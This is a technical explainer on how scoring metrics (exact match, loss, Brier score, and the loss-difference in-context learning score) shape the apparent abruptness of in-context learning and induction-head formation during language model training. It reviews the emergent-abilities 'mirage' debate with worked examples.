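# How the choice of metric changes the apparent abruptness of in-context learning during training

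## In-context learning, how it is tracked during training, and what "abrupt" can mean

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model starts training without this ability, and since 2022 many researchers have reported that it appears suddenly, within a small part of the training run. How sudden it looks depends a good deal on which metric they plot.

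A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, over billions of tokens of text, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The usual measure of how well the model predicts is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct next token, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss is better. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if one in ten, and 4.61 if one in a hundred. Because of the logarithm, a drop of 0.69 nats always means the probability doubled, whether from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

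Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. Heads are the part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that position and the ones before it, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight.

Researchers track an ability during training by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at chosen points, and running the same test on each one. The resulting curve is a line drawn through these separate measurements, plotted against either steps (updates to the weights) or the number of tokens processed so far.

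### Two senses of in-context learning

"In-context learning" has two meanings. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model has to complete the next one. A prompt might list "hello -> bonjour" and "thank you -> merci" and then stop after "goodbye ->". The prompt doesn't say to translate into French, so the model has to infer that from the examples. The 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 made this meaning famous, and few-shot learning is usually scored by how often the model gets the answer right.

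In-context learning can also mean that a model's loss falls at later positions in a text. A model should predict page three of a story better if it has the first two pages in context, because it has already processed information about the characters, subject and style. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) traces this measure to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. It argues that any task in which context non-trivially lowers the loss involves some kind of in-context learning, even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. On that view, few-shot learning is a rather narrow special case.

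Few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss between early and late tokens need not change together. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected attention heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured both. Few-shot accuracy suffered most when they disabled heads that carry a compact code for the task. The fall in loss depended more on a different group, heads that copy repeated text. They conclude that the two scores "measure two very different things". The loss results varied with model size. In the smallest models, neither group mattered more than randomly chosen heads, and in the largest, the gap between the groups narrowed. Still, a statement like "in-context learning appears at step 1,000" is incomplete without specifying which sense of in-context learning is meant.

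### How an induction head works

Induction heads are attention heads that copy repeated text, and most claims that in-context learning appears suddenly start with them. In the text "Doctor Vance closed the door. Nobody spoke. Doctor", thousands of English surnames could come next, but "Vance" followed "Doctor" the first time, so an induction head predicts "Vance" again. If each word and each full stop is one token, the general pattern is A B ... A, followed by B.

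Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies over what is there. Position 2 now holds "Vance" together with a record that "Doctor" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the final position, where the current token is "Doctor". It compares that token with the records the earlier head left behind, and position 2 matches. The head puts most of its weight there and raises the model's score for the token at that position, "Vance".

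One head could not do this alone, because a head computes the weight between two positions from what those positions contain. At the start, position 2 contains only "Vance", with no information about what came before it. An earlier layer has to add that information, so a standard transformer with a single layer cannot form an induction head.

The rule needs no knowledge about A or B, so it works even on tokens that never appeared side by side in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens, where only copying can help. Real heads do this to varying degrees, so saying that a model "has an induction head" involves a judgment about where to set the threshold on a continuous scale.

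### The 2022 observation

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers and trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. The team saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps. Six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters and only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most of them at twice the step number of the previous one. The remaining runs varied the training data or the architecture.

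Olsson and colleagues found that in every model with more than one layer, several changes happened in the same early window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed, and in-context learning, in the sense of lower loss at later positions, rose steeply. The training loss showed a small bump, a stretch where it fell faster than before or after. The overall path of the model's predictions also changed direction. They called this the phase change. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not go through it.

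Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, so they also changed the attention computation to let each position carry information about the token before it. The model then no longer needs a previous-token head. With that change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a later, more controlled test. It reduces a minimal transformer, trained on an artificial task, to 19 numbers that summarize its weights. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. Training with only those three free to change followed almost the same course, if anything slightly faster.

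The link between induction heads and the fall in loss is therefore solid for small models, but the timing in the big ones is much less certain. In the four smaller full-scale models, the checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. Olsson and colleagues warn that having so few points makes it harder to judge the shape of the curves, and makes it less surprising that things change "together". The small models have a checkpoint roughly every 50 million tokens, so they show the shape far better. Their change comes at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the headline window.

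### What "abrupt" can mean

Olsson and colleagues describe the change as abrupt, call it discontinuous in one caption, and compare it to melting ice. Others use these terms more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, applies "phase transition" to any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous and whether or not behaviour and internals change at the same moment. "Abrupt" can mean at least three different things.

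In the strictest sense, an abrupt change is a discontinuity, where the quantity jumps from one value to another without taking any value in between. This sense is hard to apply literally to training, because training changes the weights in many small steps, and a measure that depends smoothly on the weights will also change in small steps. Theorists who speak of discontinuities usually mean an idealized limit. For example, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) defines a candidate for emergence in which every finite system gives a smooth curve and only the limit of these curves has a sharp edge.

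*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a theory of how a single attention head learns to copy, and it gives a clear example of an abrupt change as the training set grows. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the loss drops discontinuously once the training set reaches about 300 examples. With linear attention, a simplified variant, the loss falls quickly but continuously, then more slowly. These changes are across training set sizes, so they don't directly imply anything about how the loss changes from step to step within one run. Similarly, ice has a sharp melting point in temperature, yet a glass of it on a table takes an hour to melt.

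A weaker claim, and the one most papers can support, is that the change is narrow. A convenient measure is the transition width, the amount of training between 10% and 90% of a metric's total change. Suppose a score rises from 0.10 to 0.90 and stays there. It has completed 10% of the change at 0.18 and 90% at 0.82. If it passes those values at 2 and 3 billion tokens, the width is 1 billion tokens. On a plot of a 10-billion-token run, that is a tenth of the horizontal axis, and the rise looks gradual. On a plot of a 300-billion-token run, the same rise at the same speed looks almost vertical, because it takes up only half a millimetre of a 15-centimetre axis.

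In the original observation by Olsson and colleagues, the change happens between 1 and 3 billion tokens, which is about a fifth of the run for their small models, the ones with good time resolution. (The comparison is rough because they marked the window by the slope of their in-context learning measure, not by a 10%-to-90% rule.) A large model trains for far longer, so the same few billion tokens take up only a narrow strip near the left edge of the plot. Part of the apparent suddenness therefore comes from how long training continued afterwards.

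Separately from its width, a change has an onset, the point in training at which a metric starts to rise according to some stated rule. The rule is needed because a curve rarely has one obvious corner. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fit a chain of straight segments to a measure of induction heads, take the first bend as the onset, and record the slope after it separately. In their experiments, the number of text sequences per update affected the onset but had no clear effect on the slope. The slope changed with the share of training passages that contain repeated word pairs, which had no clear effect on the onset. Two metrics on one run can also start to rise together but follow different curves afterward. In the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads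 and few-shot accuracy both start to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000. The induction measure rises sharply and levels off, while few-shot accuracy rises gradually until the end of training.

"Abrupt" can also mean unforeseen: nothing that anyone had measured earlier gave warning. This is the claim that worries people who want to know what a model will be able to do before it can do it, and it is independent of width. A narrow change can keep to a timetable. Aoyama and colleagues found that a short formula gives the number of training tokens *N* at which induction heads start to form, from the number of sequences per update *B* and the length of each sequence in tokens *C*:

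$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 sequences per update and about 410 million for 512. It omits model size because size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed onsets correlated at 0.986. The exponents come from a regression over finished runs, but a developer could use the formula to predict the onset before starting the next run. A developer with only a single run and a still-flat curve could not have derived it.

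Predicting a change in behaviour from within a single training run is much less well established. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes that precede a change in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers analysed the finished mechanism, worked out what to look for, and then searched the saved checkpoints for it. This shows that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone would have recognized it at the time.

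All three claims concern a curve, and a curve has more than the model in it. Zhao makes the ingredients explicit by defining an ability as an average score,

$$A_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, m(M_t, x, y)\, \right]$$

where $M_t$ is the model at time *t* in training, *x* and *y* are test questions and their correct answers, and *m* is the rule that turns the model's output into a number. Swap *m* for another rule and the curve changes shape, although every checkpoint is the same as before. Critics of "emergent abilities" in larger models have argued that many reported jumps come from *m* alone. For in-context learning during training, the question is which kinds of abruptness belong to $M_t$, and would survive any reasonable choice of *m*, and which belong to the plot.

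## How a scoring rule can turn steady progress into an apparent jump

The claim that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself comes from a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples, many of them few-shot tasks. On one arithmetic test, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply.

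Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model's chance of getting each token right may improve smoothly with size, while a nonlinear or discontinuous score of the same outputs stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's claim is more cautious. Some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but language models may still have real ones.

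### From the probability of one token to a score

Suppose the right answer is *L* tokens long, and the model has the same probability *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so on average it comes to

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score on a five-token answer is 3% when *p* is 0.5, 33% when *p* is 0.8 and 77% when *p* is 0.95.

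Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the distance is about

$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

or 2.5, 1 and 0.25 tokens in the same three cases. A given gain in *p* lowers it by the same amount wherever the gain happens.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar pair of scores. The usual one is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. A continuous alternative is the Brier score, where lower is better. With two options, it is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right option. If $p$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the usual score goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score goes from 0.260 to 0.240.

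A small test set can also hide low accuracy. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. If *p* is 0.3, the model gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, so it will most likely score zero on this test, and the plot will show no ability even though the model has a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, and introduce one step of their derivation as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". The error can be large. Suppose *p* is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.50 on the other half. The average is 0.745, and $0.745^{10}$ is 5%. But the true exact-match score on ten-token answers is 45%, nearly all of it from the easy half. So $p^L$ can indicate the shape of the curve when questions are similarly difficult, but it is a poor way to convert average per-token accuracy into an average exact-match score.

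### The evidence across model sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact match rose sharply with model size, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ implies. Smoothness is hard to judge from four sizes, though, especially when the two largest differ by a factor of 26.

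"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. In a hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. In a more direct test with Google's LaMDA models, tasks that showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade showed none under the Brier score.

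Researchers have also produced jumps deliberately by changing the scoring rule. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured average error. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear abruptly. This proves that a scoring rule can be enough to create a jump, but not that it created any particular published jump.

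### The same algebra during training

During training, *p* changes with time *t*, and a score *f*(*p*) changes with it. The chain rule gives the slope of the score:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = f'(p)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The first factor depends on the scoring rule and the second on the model. For exact match, $f'(p) = L\,p^{L-1}$. With ten tokens ($L = 10$), this multiplier is 0.02 when *p* is 0.5, about 4 when *p* is 0.91, and 10 when *p* is 1. Exact match therefore suppresses early progress and magnifies late progress. The apparent abruptness also depends on how fast *p* is changing when the multiplier gets large.

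For a worked example, take the log-odds, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, and let them rise at a constant rate of one unit per time τ. Then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t/\tau}}$$

with *t* = 0 at the moment when *p* is one half. Nothing sudden happens to the model on this path. The table gives the times at which several scores complete 10% and 90% of their total change, in units of τ. The row for loss assumes that training starts with *p* at 0.00001.

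| Measure | 10% of the change | 90% of the change | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the token | −10.36 | −0.77 | 9.59 |
| Brier score, $(1-p)^2$ | −2.92 | 0.77 | 3.69 |
| Probability *p* | −2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Exact match, 10 tokens | 1.35 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| Exact match, 100 tokens | 3.76 | 6.86 | 3.10 |

Exact match on ten tokens has a transition width of 3.20τ, about a quarter narrower than the 4.39τ for the probability of one token. The delay is much more noticeable. Exact match reaches 10% about 3.5τ after the probability does, which is 350 million tokens later if τ is 100 million training tokens. Each tenfold increase in answer length adds roughly another 2.3τ to the delay, without limit. Longer answers hardly sharpen the rise, though, and its width never falls below 3.08τ.

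By the chain rule, the slope of the score is the slope of *p* times a multiplier. On this path, *p* rises fastest at 0.5, where the ten-token multiplier is tiny. By the time the multiplier is large, *p* is close to 1 and has slowed down. The two effects mostly cancel, so the steepest slope of the score rises only from 0.25 per τ for a single token to 0.35 for ten.

If *p* instead climbed in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a time *T*, its width would be 0.8*T*. Exact match would have a width of 0.195*T* on ten tokens, about a quarter as much, and 0.022*T* on a hundred. In this case the scoring rule does turn a slow climb into a near-vertical one. But this much sharpening requires *p* to keep rising at the same rate until it reaches 1, and there will be less if *p* levels off on the way.

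On the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use as their illustration, exact match doesn't sharpen the curve at all, at least on the logarithmic axis that plots of model size normally use. They let the loss per token fall as a power of the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* > 0 and α < 0, which gives

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad p^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Multiplying by *L* in the exponent has the same effect as increasing *c*, so on a logarithmic axis the curve for a long answer is the one-token curve shifted to the right. If α = −1/2, a ten-token answer needs 100 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same score, but both scores rise from 10% to 90% over a 480-fold increase in size. A plot can still make the longer answer look more abrupt if its range of sizes includes only the flat top of the one-token curve but the steep middle of the longer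 answer's curve. Having too few large models and too few test questions adds to the effect, and Schaeffer and colleagues name both as causes alongside the metric.

The floor from a small test set also hides early progress during training. On the log-odds path, ten-token exact match reaches 1%, the lowest nonzero score possible on 100 questions, at 0.54τ. With 10,000 questions, the lowest nonzero score is 0.01%, and exact match reaches it almost one τ earlier. On the smaller test set, improvement therefore seems to start at the first nonzero checkpoint, although it started earlier.

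Greedy accuracy is the extreme case. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token, so the score on one prompt with a one-token answer is either 0 or 1. Suppose the right token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.32 over a billion training tokens while its strongest rival's falls from 0.32 to 0.30. Accuracy on that prompt jumps from 0 to 1 when the right token overtakes its rival, no matter how slowly the probabilities change. Averaged over many prompts, as in measured accuracy curves for repeated tokens, accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token is ahead. A steep average curve therefore shows that the right token took the lead on many prompts at about the same time, which a step on a single prompt can't show.

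### Probability against log-probability

The probability of the correct token also hides a great deal of early learning, even though it is continuous, unlike exact match and greedy accuracy. If a model raises this probability from 0.00001 to 0.01, its loss on that token falls by 6.9 nats. Going from 0.01 to certainty lowers the loss by only another 4.6 nats. On a plot of probability from 0 to 1, the first and larger improvement takes up the bottom 1% of the vertical axis and looks like a flat line.

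On the log-odds path, the loss drops by almost exactly one nat per τ while *p* is small, and then levels off. It has completed 90% of its fall at −0.77τ, when *p* is 0.32 and a ten-token answer is entirely correct about once in 100,000 attempts. Learning could therefore look nearly finished on a plot of the loss but not yet started on a plot of exact match for the same checkpoints.

The Brier score is also insensitive to changes at low probabilities, and the table shows that its transition is narrower than that of the probability itself. Replacing a discontinuous metric with a continuous one therefore doesn't guarantee a more gradual curve. Continuity only ensures that the metric doesn't add a discontinuity of its own. How much a continuous metric stretches or compresses a change depends on its slope over the range where the model's output is changing.

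### What carries over to training time

The same algebra applies to training time as to model size, because *f* acts on *p* in the same way whether extra parameters or extra training raised it, but the assumption that *p* rises smoothly doesn't carry over. For model size, Schaeffer and colleagues had some reason to assume this from scaling laws, the measured regularities by which test loss falls as a power of model size. These laws describe a loss averaged over all kinds of text, so they reveal little about one ability at one stage of one training run. Olsson and colleagues found a bump at that stage even in the average loss. Zhao counts thresholds in the metric as only one possible origin of an apparent jump, and the formation of a new internal mechanism as another. Showing that a jump in a particular run is an artifact therefore requires plotting the underlying quantity for that run and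 finding that it moved steadily.

A smooth curve on some metric doesn't show that progress was steady, because any continuous rising curve becomes a straight line if one stretches the vertical axis suitably. The choice of metric therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result. One good reason to choose loss is that it is the quantity training lowers. As long as a higher *p* always gives a higher score, though, rescaling can't turn a true plateau into a slope or change which of two checkpoints is ahead. If the log-probability of the right token stays level for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, the natural explanation is a change in the model's rate of learning.

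### Replies to the argument

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA models showed emergent abilities, the loss improved across the smaller models even though their scores stayed close to random. This supports the view that the models were making progress the scores didn't measure. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also has what they call an "elbow", a change of slope at the model size where the error rate begins to fall, and exact match can't have caused that change in the loss.

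Wei and colleagues also rescored three emergent writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure the overlap between the model's text and a reference, and the third, BLEURT, is a trained model that rates how similar they are. In simulations in their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and one form of ROUGE fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. If each token is correct independently with probability $p$, those shares are roughly $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and $p^4$. Their geometric mean is $p^{2.5}$, so BLEU behaves like exact match on an answer of two or three tokens. A metric can therefore give partial credit that isn't proportional to $p$, which weakens the reply from Wei and colleagues.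 It doesn't fully answer that reply, because the simulations don't cover BLEURT and the elbow in the loss is still unexplained.

Token edit distance also has problems. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested it on a word-unscrambling task. As models got larger, edit distance improved steadily and then went flat, while exact match rose sharply. Edit distance hardly separated easy questions from hard ones, and it correlated poorly with exact match. The poor correlation is the most serious problem, because if every token had the same independent probability *p* of being correct, both scores would be functions of *p*, and either would determine the other. On this task they don't, so the smooth curve and the sharp one do not both reflect a single steadily rising quantity.

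Wu and Lo also used a version of the Brier score on multiple-choice tests, with 56 models. The score rose smoothly on questions in Persian but still rose sharply on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects. They argue that the score stays flat before the rise because answers to hard questions at first get worse as models grow, which cancels out the improvement on easy ones. In larger models, both improve. When this happens, averaging over questions hides the early change, and a better scoring rule for each question wouldn't reveal it.

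### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) mostly reject the mirage argument in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which they have since extended with work from 2026. One of their objections is that edit distance ignores the size of a numerical error. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This objection is fair for arithmetic, where being close has a numerical meaning, but weaker for in-context copying of random tokens, where a token is either right or wrong.

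They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues' extra test data look smooth partly because the plot has a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up a single division. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A smooth curve on a logarithmic axis is good evidence that the rise was predictable, which is half of what Schaeffer and colleagues set out to show, but it is no evidence that the rise was gradual. For anyone relying on the model, going from 10% to nearly 100% is a large change.

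Their third objection is to the BIG-Bench analysis, which flagged an ability as emergent only when the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times a typical step between neighbouring models. Most people would call scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% a jump, but they give a ratio of only 8.5. The hand-labelled list doesn't depend on this threshold.

Newer results in the survey conflict. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found continuous, often wavy curves on all twelve benchmarks, with no sharp transition. Pooling so many model families could blur jumps that occur at a different model size in each family, although their statistics allow for differences in architecture. Other studies, including one by Du and colleagues that used the Brier score, have found jumps that remain under continuous measures.

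A 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao who wrote the monograph) suggests a third possibility, which Berti and colleagues describe as unrelated to thresholds in the metric. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes grew smoothly with size, but a plot with one run per size could show a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds. In further experiments with larger language models, the runs still fell into separate groups under a continuous score based on loss.

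When performance is plotted against model size, each point is a separately trained model, so differences between random seeds can create a jump between neighbouring points. A curve over training follows a single model, so its jumps need another explanation. Averaging training curves over seeds can hide jumps, because runs that each change abruptly at different times can average out to a gentle slope.

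Some philosophers and complexity scientists think the argument about curves is irrelevant to whether an ability is emergent. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that plotting a continuous metric doesn't change the fact that the model acquired the ability, and prefers not to define emergence by the steepness of a curve. This is a reasonable view of what "emergent" should mean, but it doesn't address how quickly the model acquired the ability, which is why the steepness of the curve still matters.

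According to the same survey, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. They want to see a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Researchers have identified such a mechanism for few of the abilities in the debate over model size. For in-context learning, in the sense of lower loss at later tokens, the induction head is a strong candidate, and researchers can follow its formation through the attention weights without scoring any answers.

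## The in-context learning score, a difference between two losses

The best-known plot of in-context learning appearing suddenly has no exact-match threshold behind it. Olsson and colleagues plotted a difference between two average losses, one at an early position in the text and one at a late position. If $L_i(t)$ is the loss on the *i*-th token at time *t* in training, averaged over many texts, the in-context learning score is

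$$S(t) = L_{50}(t) - L_{500}(t)$$

A model that predicts the 500th token no better than the 50th scores 0. At a score of 0.4 nats, the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4}$ is 1.49. (The comparison is between geometric means, because the loss averages logarithms.)

Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". Their test texts were 512 tokens long, so the 500th token is close to the end. Fifty tokens are enough to establish the language and the kind of document, but still leave most of the text to come. They averaged over 10,000 texts and used the same texts for every checkpoint. If the 500th token is unusually hard in some of them, that affects every checkpoint, so it shifts the whole curve up or down more than it adds jaggedness.

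The sign of the score varies between published plots. The 2022 paper formally defines it as $L_{500} - L_{50}$, so more in-context learning gives a more negative number, although the paper discusses its results in positive amounts. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the negative sign in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, so they describe a small language model's acquisition of in-context learning as a "drop" in the score. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign so that higher is better. They also renamed the quantity "token-loss difference", because they reserve "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks. All values below are $L_{50} - L_{500}$.

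### A jump to 0.4 nats, then a plateau

The score in Olsson and colleagues' models was under 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training. They report that over 75% of the final score forms during the phase change. Model size made almost no difference to the final score, which was roughly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

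They used the slope of the score to decide where the window begins and ends, so the score rises steeply inside the window by construction. Any rising curve has a steepest part. They found that the steep part takes up little of the run and that other measurements change during the same stretch.

The subtraction also affects how abrupt the change looks, because it removes any change in loss that the two positions share, which is most of the change during training. It can't bend a curve as exact match does. The models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 11.1 nats at every position and a score of 0. If it finishes training with a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the loss at token 500 has fallen by 8.5 nats, but only 0.4 of those, less than 5%, are specific to the later token and show up in the score. If those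 0.4 nats arrive within a short window, the score changes abruptly and has a narrow transition width, while the loss at token 500, plotted alone, falls over a much longer stretch and gets only a little steeper in the window.

### Two tests for an artifact

Olsson and colleagues asked whether the jump might come from their choice of positions. Their first test was to measure, at every position and every checkpoint, how fast the loss falls as the context gets longer. They took the derivative with respect to the logarithm of the position, which treats each doubling of the context as an equal step. The score is the total of this derivative between the two chosen positions:

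$$S = -\int_{\ln 50}^{\ln 500} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ln i}\; d\ln i$$

The context doubles 3.3 times between token 50 and token 500, so a score of 0.4 means that each doubling lowers the loss by 0.12 nats on average. Before the window, the average reduction per doubling is less than 0.05 nats.

The derivative showed the same change across the whole range, which rules out a fluke at token 50 or token 500. Early in training, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50, but after the phase change it kept improving past that point.

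It also shows that the choice of token 50 affects how abrupt the change looks. Before the window, the models were already using context, but only to improve over roughly the first 50 tokens. The abrupt change is in their use of longer contexts. A score that starts at token 50 leaves out the earlier improvement. A score that compared token 5 with token 500 would already be above zero before the window, and the jump would be a smaller share of its total.

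In the second test, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at token 8,192, the last the full-scale models could take in, from the loss at various earlier positions. The result varied only slightly between models whichever earlier position they used, and for some positions small models scored slightly higher than large ones. The similar scores across model sizes therefore don't depend on choosing positions 50 and 500.

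This test compares models with one another, though, so it can't show that the rise during training would be equally steep for other pairs of positions. The evidence for that is the derivative, which covers only positions up to 512.

The second test also led to an explanation for the equal scores. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens and all of it by token 50, so subtracting the two losses cancels it. Large models may extract more from those first few tokens, or they may have learned enough about the world in training to predict well with less context. A score that starts at token 50 can't distinguish these possibilities because it leaves out the tokens where the gap develops.

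### The effect of repeated text

Neither test changed the mix of text, which matters more than the positions. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, called HAPAX, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted, meaning those that complete a pair of tokens already in the context. The normal model's score rose suddenly, as in 2022. The HAPAX model's score got worse during training, even though the model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

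Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the normal model's score did not rise suddenly and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. They conclude that the jump in the usual score mostly reflects copying. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, so small differences between the two models mean little, but the jump's disappearance can be seen in the normal model alone.

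Simple arithmetic shows how copying alone could produce a jump of the right size. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens at position *i* that copying can predict, and suppose the model's loss is *C* on those tokens and *N* on all others, regardless of position. Then

$$L_i = N - r_i\,(N - C), \qquad S = (r_{500} - r_{50})\,(N - C)$$

Repeats are more common later in a text, because there is more to repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that copying can predict 5% of tokens at position 50 and 25% at position 500. If the model's advantage on copyable tokens, $N - C$, grows from 0.5 to 2 nats, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The score could therefore make its whole jump without any improvement on text that doesn't repeat. The height of the plateau also depends on how repetitive the test text is, so scores from different collections of text are hard to compare.

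### How a difference misleads

The score can stay level or fall while a model improves at both positions. The table gives invented losses and the corresponding probabilities for three checkpoints of one run.

| Checkpoint | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score | Probability at token 50 | Probability at token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
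| Third | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 6.7% | 9.1% |

Between the first and second checkpoints, both losses fall by one nat and the score doesn't change. By the third, the loss at token 50 has fallen by another 0.3 nats and the loss at token 500 by another 0.2, so the score drops by a quarter, even though the third checkpoint has the lowest loss of the three at both positions.

Subtracting probabilities instead of losses would show the later token's advantage growing from 0.9 to about 2.4 percentage points between the first two checkpoints and then staying level. With losses, the same model outputs show in-context learning staying flat and then declining.

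In general, the rate of change of the score is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(-\frac{dL_{500}}{dt}\right) - \left(-\frac{dL_{50}}{dt}\right)$$

where each bracket is the speed at which the model is improving at that position. The score rises when the model improves faster at token 500 than at token 50, and it falls when the reverse is true. It also rises if the model gets worse at token 50 while token 500 stays the same.

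Olsson and colleagues produced rises of this last kind by removing single attention heads from small trained models. They measured the score again after each removal, keeping the attention weights of all the heads at their values in the intact model. In attention-only models, removing an induction head lowered the score, and almost all of the score appeared to come from induction heads. For most of the other heads, removal raised the score.

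Their explanation is that a model can often predict the same token either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. If the damage weakens the general knowledge, the context can partly compensate, and the score goes up. For example, if the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.4 at the earlier position and from 2.6 to 2.8 at the later one, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model has become worse at both positions.

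### Why a plateau need not mean that nothing is changing

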